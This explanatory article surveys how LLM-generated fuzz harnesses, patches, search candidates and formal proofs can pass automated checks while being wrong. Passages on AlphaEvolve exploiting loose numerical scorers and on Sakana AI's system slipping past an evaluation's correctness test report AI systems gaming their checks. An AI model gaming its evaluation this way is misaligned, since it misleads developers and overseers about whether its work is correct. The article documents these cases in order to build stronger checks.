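| ProteusFuzz | Extends PromeFuzz | 439 | 4 |
| FuzzAgent | Language-model agents also inspect the program's data at the crash | 128 | 102 |

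PromptFuzz's short test catches a harness that fails on common inputs, but one that misuses the library only on rare inputs can pass and crash hours later.

PromeFuzz's 315 false reports mostly came from missing evidence. In 239 cases, the verdict depended on values that exist only while the program runs. In another 55, the relevant rule was missing from the prompt. The model misread sufficient evidence in only 21 cases, so a stronger model with the same prompt might not have done much better.

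FuzzAgent, a tool by Lyu and colleagues, recovers the state of the objects involved in a crash. In the libaom case, this would reveal an image labelled I444 but with memory allocated for I420. The tool then looks up the rules for that kind of object. If the harness broke one, FuzzAgent sends the harness back for repair instead of reporting a bug.

This filter still let through 26 false reports. In 12 cases, the agent didn't find the relevant rule in the documentation, and in eight it drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. The researchers withdrew the other six after hearing from the library's maintainers. When they replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with the newer GLM-5.2, the new model recognised 14 of the 20 reports in the first two groups as harness errors.

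Lyu and colleagues judged the crashes found by their own tool, FuzzAgent, and by its competitors, which could have favoured FuzzAgent. But maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of its 102 bugs, so most of them don't rest on the researchers' judgement alone. The table doesn't show how many real bugs each filter threw away.

Reproducing a crash without the generated harness is the best evidence that the bug is in the library, because none of the model's code is running. FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom, and seven of them also occur in the library's own command-line programs when a user supplies a crafted file or argument.

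*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) presents HarnessAgent, which found 15 real bugs but triggered 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness called an internal function before the library was in the required state, or passed it a buffer of the wrong size.

### A filter that relies on "impossible"

Internal functions are a particular problem for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's harness generator for a service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. It targets functions that existing tests rarely reach, and these often receive only data that other code has already validated. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example from libraw, which reads camera files. One of libraw's functions expects a complete image object, but the generated harness gave it up to 2,048 random bytes, so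 the resulting crash is poor evidence that any photo file could crash libraw.

In tests on 1,555 functions, OSS-Fuzz-Gen's own agents attributed about 70% of crashes to the harness. Amusuo and colleagues tried to prevent such crashes by having another agent work out the rules for calling each function before the model wrote the harness. The share of harnesses that obeyed all these rules rose from 39% to 63%, as judged by a language model, but crashes fell by only about 5%, from 5,080 to 4,835. Of 20 remaining crashes that the researchers examined, 16 occurred in code outside the function that the agent had analysed.

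They also added an agent that examines crashes after the run. It reads the code that calls the crashing function and decides whether the crash could occur when the program starts from its normal entry point. The agent dismissed 1,696 (61%) of the 2,785 crashes that the earlier triage had accepted as program errors.

Each dismissal is a claim that no input to the whole program leads to the crash, and the tool doesn't check that claim. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses and judged only ten reliable. In five, the agent had looked for the crash in the wrong place. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same verdict all three times on only 137. A flawed analysis can still end in the right verdict, so these figures don't measure the share of real bugs that the filter discards, but they show that a developer can't treat a dismissed crash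 as harmless.

Whether a crash can be dismissed depends on which programs the question covers. A function in FlatBuffers, a data-storage library, reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. The agent dismissed the crash because the program `flatc` verifies the buffer before calling this function, and the researchers considered the dismissal correct. However, another program that skipped the verification could still crash.

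A safer tool would ask the model for an input to the complete program, such as a file, and run the program on it. If no attempt reproduced the crash, the tool could list the crash as undecided instead of false.

### Testing the harness first

False reports waste maintainers' time, and some maintainers now distrust automated tools because of them. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, contacted the maintainers of 50 open-source projects about AI-generated harnesses. More than half never replied, and 10% refused outright. Those with concerns mostly mentioned false reports from earlier tools.

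The researchers therefore built QuartetFuzz, which tests a harness before the main search begins. An agent first collects the library's rules and must cite a file and line for each one. After the model writes the harness, an agent picks the rules that the code seems most likely to break and writes inputs designed to break them. The tool runs these inputs to see whether they reach the intended function and whether anything crashes. If the model attributes a crash to the harness, it must fix the harness and try again.

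These tests caught 44 crashes caused by faulty generated harnesses. Sheng and colleagues then submitted 42 bug reports. Developers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 undecided reports as correct. If all 11 were wrong, the rate would be 31%.

People write faulty harnesses too. Sheng and colleagues ran the same tests on 586 harnesses that open-source projects were already using and reported faults in 53, of which maintainers have confirmed 45. Fourteen of the faulty harnesses caused false crashes, while others kept the fuzzer from reaching code it should have tested. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a harness called two functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer found an invalid memory read that had been in the code for more than 25 years.

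### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored bugs

A competition can avoid disputes over harnesses by specifying them in advance. DARPA, a US defence research agency, did this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching open-source software for vulnerabilities and writing patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. The 48 scored tasks all came with harnesses and together contained 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers had written most of the vulnerabilities for the competition so that models couldn't have learned them in training.

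Teams earned one to two points for an input that triggered a vulnerability and three to six for a patch, with more for faster submissions. They could also earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from a conventional bug detector was correct, and up to seven for correctly grouping the findings about one vulnerability. They could lose up to seven points for a wrong group. The organisers also reduced a team's score for a task if many of its submissions were wrong, but a team with 50% accuracy lost only 6%.

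The organisers ran each input themselves, by default 100 times. One bug in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second execution, so teams that tested their inputs once threw away valid ones. Another bug, in a video decoder, was an integer overflow that the most common error detector doesn't report, and only one team handled it correctly. In both cases, teams lost correct results because their own checks were too strict or looked for the wrong sign of failure.

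Of the 13 warnings, eight described real vulnerabilities and five were false. Three teams mainly accepted a warning if they had an input that crashed the program at the place it described. This method can confirm a warning but can't refute one, so these teams submitted no verdicts of "incorrect". Team Atlanta, which won the competition, also matched crashing inputs to two of the false warnings. The crashes were real but weren't evidence for what the warnings claimed. Two teams that let a language model judge the warnings could submit either verdict, and got nine and ten of the 13 right.

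Excluding duplicates, 84% of all submitted inputs were correct, but only 49% of patches were. Much of the difference comes from two teams that submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks. The other five teams had a combined patch accuracy of 82%.

### Patches that stopped the crash and were still wrong

One input that triggers a vulnerability is enough to show that it exists. Showing that a patch is correct takes much more, because it must be impossible for any input to trigger the vulnerability, and the program must otherwise still do what it should. In the final, the organisers tested each patch on the inputs from every team, which is a harder test than using one team's inputs. But passing on a finite set of inputs can't establish either condition.

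After the competition, Zhang and colleagues measured how many wrong patches an automatic check of this kind accepts. They tested two patching agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system), giving both a crashing input and an error report for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. A patch passed the automatic check if the program compiled, no longer crashed on the input and passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%).

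The wrong patches had several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Hides the symptom | In the PDF library PDFBox, a patch capped the number of passes through an endless loop but left its cause in place |
| Fixes only part of the problem | A patch made PDFBox's XML parser safer but omitted a critical security setting |
| Changes correct behaviour | In the image library libavif, a patch produced wrong colours at the edges of images |
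| Adds a new bug | In systemd, a patch removed a call that frees memory, so the program now leaks it |
| Misunderstands the data | In the network analyser Wireshark, patches treated the length that a packet states for itself as a verified length |

A patch that caps a loop can pass the tests and still be wrong. Suppose a parser hangs on a file whose entries refer to each other in a circle, and a patch ends the hang by stopping the parser after 1,000 entries. The functional tests still pass because their files have only about 50 entries, but the parser now drops the last 200 entries of a valid file with 1,200.

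The teams with the most accurate patches tested them on several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model review the change. Shellphish, for example, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its patches were correct. Its strict filtering may have held back good patches, since Team Atlanta submitted 31 correct ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these safeguards separately, so their study doesn't establish which helped most.

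A tool could also compare the program's behaviour before and after the patch. On inputs that don't trigger the vulnerability, the two versions should usually behave the same. Running both on thousands of valid images could have exposed the wrong colours in libavif, even if nobody had written a test for them. This comparison wouldn't find a vulnerability that the patch only partly fixed, and further fuzzing is more useful for that.

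Better models also reduce the problem. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment with agents from early 2026. The best ones correctly patched about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. About 20% of their patches that passed the automatic check were wrong, down from 38%. The team ran each agent only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

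### Scores that a search can inflate

Some systems score each suggestion and keep the best ones, instead of accepting or rejecting each one. A flaw in the scoring program is especially harmful in these systems. If one suggestion in 100,000 gets an impossibly good score by mistake, it goes to the top of the list, and the system bases its next suggestions on it.

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models write and modify programs, and a scoring program selects which versions to keep. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used it to look for mathematical constructions and found that it was very good at exploiting loose numerical checks. It produced candidates that scored well but didn't solve the intended problem.

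A rounding tolerance alone can let a wrong result pass a check. Suppose the task is to arrange points so that certain distances are equal, and the scorer counts two distances as equal if they differ by less than a billionth. A search could then crowd all the points into a space less than a billionth across. Every distance would be less than a billionth, so the scorer would count them all as equal.

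Georgiev and his co-authors tightened the checks by using exact arithmetic or *interval arithmetic*, and by assuming the worst case where a value was uncertain. Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number with a range that certainly contains the true value. If a length lies between 3.14 and 3.15, twice that length lies between 6.28 and 6.30, so a scorer that must confirm the doubled length is below 6.29 rejects the construction. A scorer that simply doubled 3.14 would get 6.28 and accept it. The stricter scorer may reject some valid constructions, but rounding can no longer make an invalid one pass.

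Testing only selected points can also miss errors. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a checker for mathematics problems that tested some answers by trying sample values. On a set of 20 problems, it wrongly passed three answers because each time the sample left out the value that would have exposed the mistake. More samples would make such errors rarer but could still miss a value that lies between two of them. An algebraic method that solves for all values at once avoids this problem for the equations it can handle.

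In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote code for graphics processors (GPUs), and reported speedups of ten to a hundred times. Outside users tried the code and found that some of it was wrong or slow. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness test. The company strengthened the evaluation and revised its claims.

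When the score depends on speed, a program that can evade the correctness test scores best by skipping the work. A scorer can make this harder by running each program in a separate process with no access to the expected answers, and by comparing its output with that of a trusted version on fresh inputs. An extreme speedup is also a good reason to read the code before announcing the result.

A check can also be switched off by accident. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for filtering what a chatbot receives and writes. One setting appears to turn on fact-checking but has no effect unless the user also enables a separate component. With that component off, all 30 contradictory statements in the test got through, and the software gave no warning. A simple safeguard is to submit a statement that the check should reject and confirm that it does.

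### When the model supplies part of the question

Yin's main subject is a different failure, in which the checker works correctly on the wrong question. Yin built a system that splits a mathematics problem into parts, solves them, checks the results and combines them into an answer. A language model does everything except the checking, which uses SymPy, a conventional algebra program. The checker gave the right verdict in all 42 of its own test cases, but the system still produced wrong answers in three ways:

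- *Wrong subproblems.* The model split the problem incorrectly. The checker confirmed the solutions to the parts, but they didn't add up to a solution of the original problem.
- *A changed answer.* The parts were correct, but the model altered the result when it combined them. In one case, the right answer was the range from 0 to 1, and the model gave −1 to 1.
- *A condition from the model.* The model told the checker what to test. If it had misunderstood the problem, the checker tested its answer against the same misunderstanding.

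The second failure can be fixed by checking the final answer as well as the steps. Yin added such a check, and it caught the wrong range. For the other two, a person or program other than the model has to supply the question being checked. For example, a program might take the equation directly from the problem text, or a person might write the condition to be tested.

The condition also has to match everything the problem asks for. In one problem, Yin's system gave only 2 when the solutions were 0 and 2. The checker substituted 2 and accepted it. As with the incomplete inverses in Gordian, testing only the suggested values couldn't reveal that one was missing. The repair was to have SymPy find the complete set of solutions and compare it with the model's set.

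In three runs, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of the 20 problems. The same model alone, without any checker, solved all 20 every time. Yin attributes most of the variation to how the model split the problems. The study is small, with one author and one family of models, and the problems were too easy to show whether checking could help on harder ones. But it does show that adding a correct checker can make a system worse if the model first has to rewrite the question.

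### What a proof checker certifies

Computer-checked proofs have the same weak point. A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof of it, and checks that each step follows logically from the previous ones. It can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the intended meaning isn't part of its input.

Suppose a model has to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes this:

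```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p + q = n
```

In words, every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two natural numbers p and q. The model has left out the condition that p and q are prime, so the theorem is trivial, because p = 0 and q = n always works. Lean would correctly accept that proof, since the statement is true. The only mistake is the theorem's name, which refers to the version with primes.

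Other mismatches are harder to spot. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, just as a verifier can prove anything after assuming a condition that rules out every execution. Standard definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, guard against this with a human check. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another looks for errors. They repeat this until the second copy accepts the proof or they reach a limit. The model then translates the proof into Lean. A person compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with the original theorem, and Lean checks every step between them.

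The two researchers show that if neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the Lean proof is a valid proof of the intended theorem, whatever errors the model made. This guarantee doesn't cover the proof in ordinary language, which may contain a mistake that isn't in the Lean proof.

This division of work makes sense because a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. The person also has to read any new definitions that the statement uses, since a wrong definition can change its meaning just as a missing condition can. One example that satisfies all the premises shows that they don't contradict each other. It is also suspicious if the proof never uses one of the premises. The proof of the faulty Goldbach statement works equally well for odd numbers, which suggests that something is missing. It is safest for a person to write the formal statement before the model starts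 and to let the model add only the proof.

Even reading the statements can take a long time. Le Duc and Liberti applied their method to 66 conjectures in number theory and initially reported that it had settled almost a third of them. In the November 2025 version, they warn readers not to accept any of the proofs yet, because translating them into Lean, partly by hand, was taking much longer than expected.
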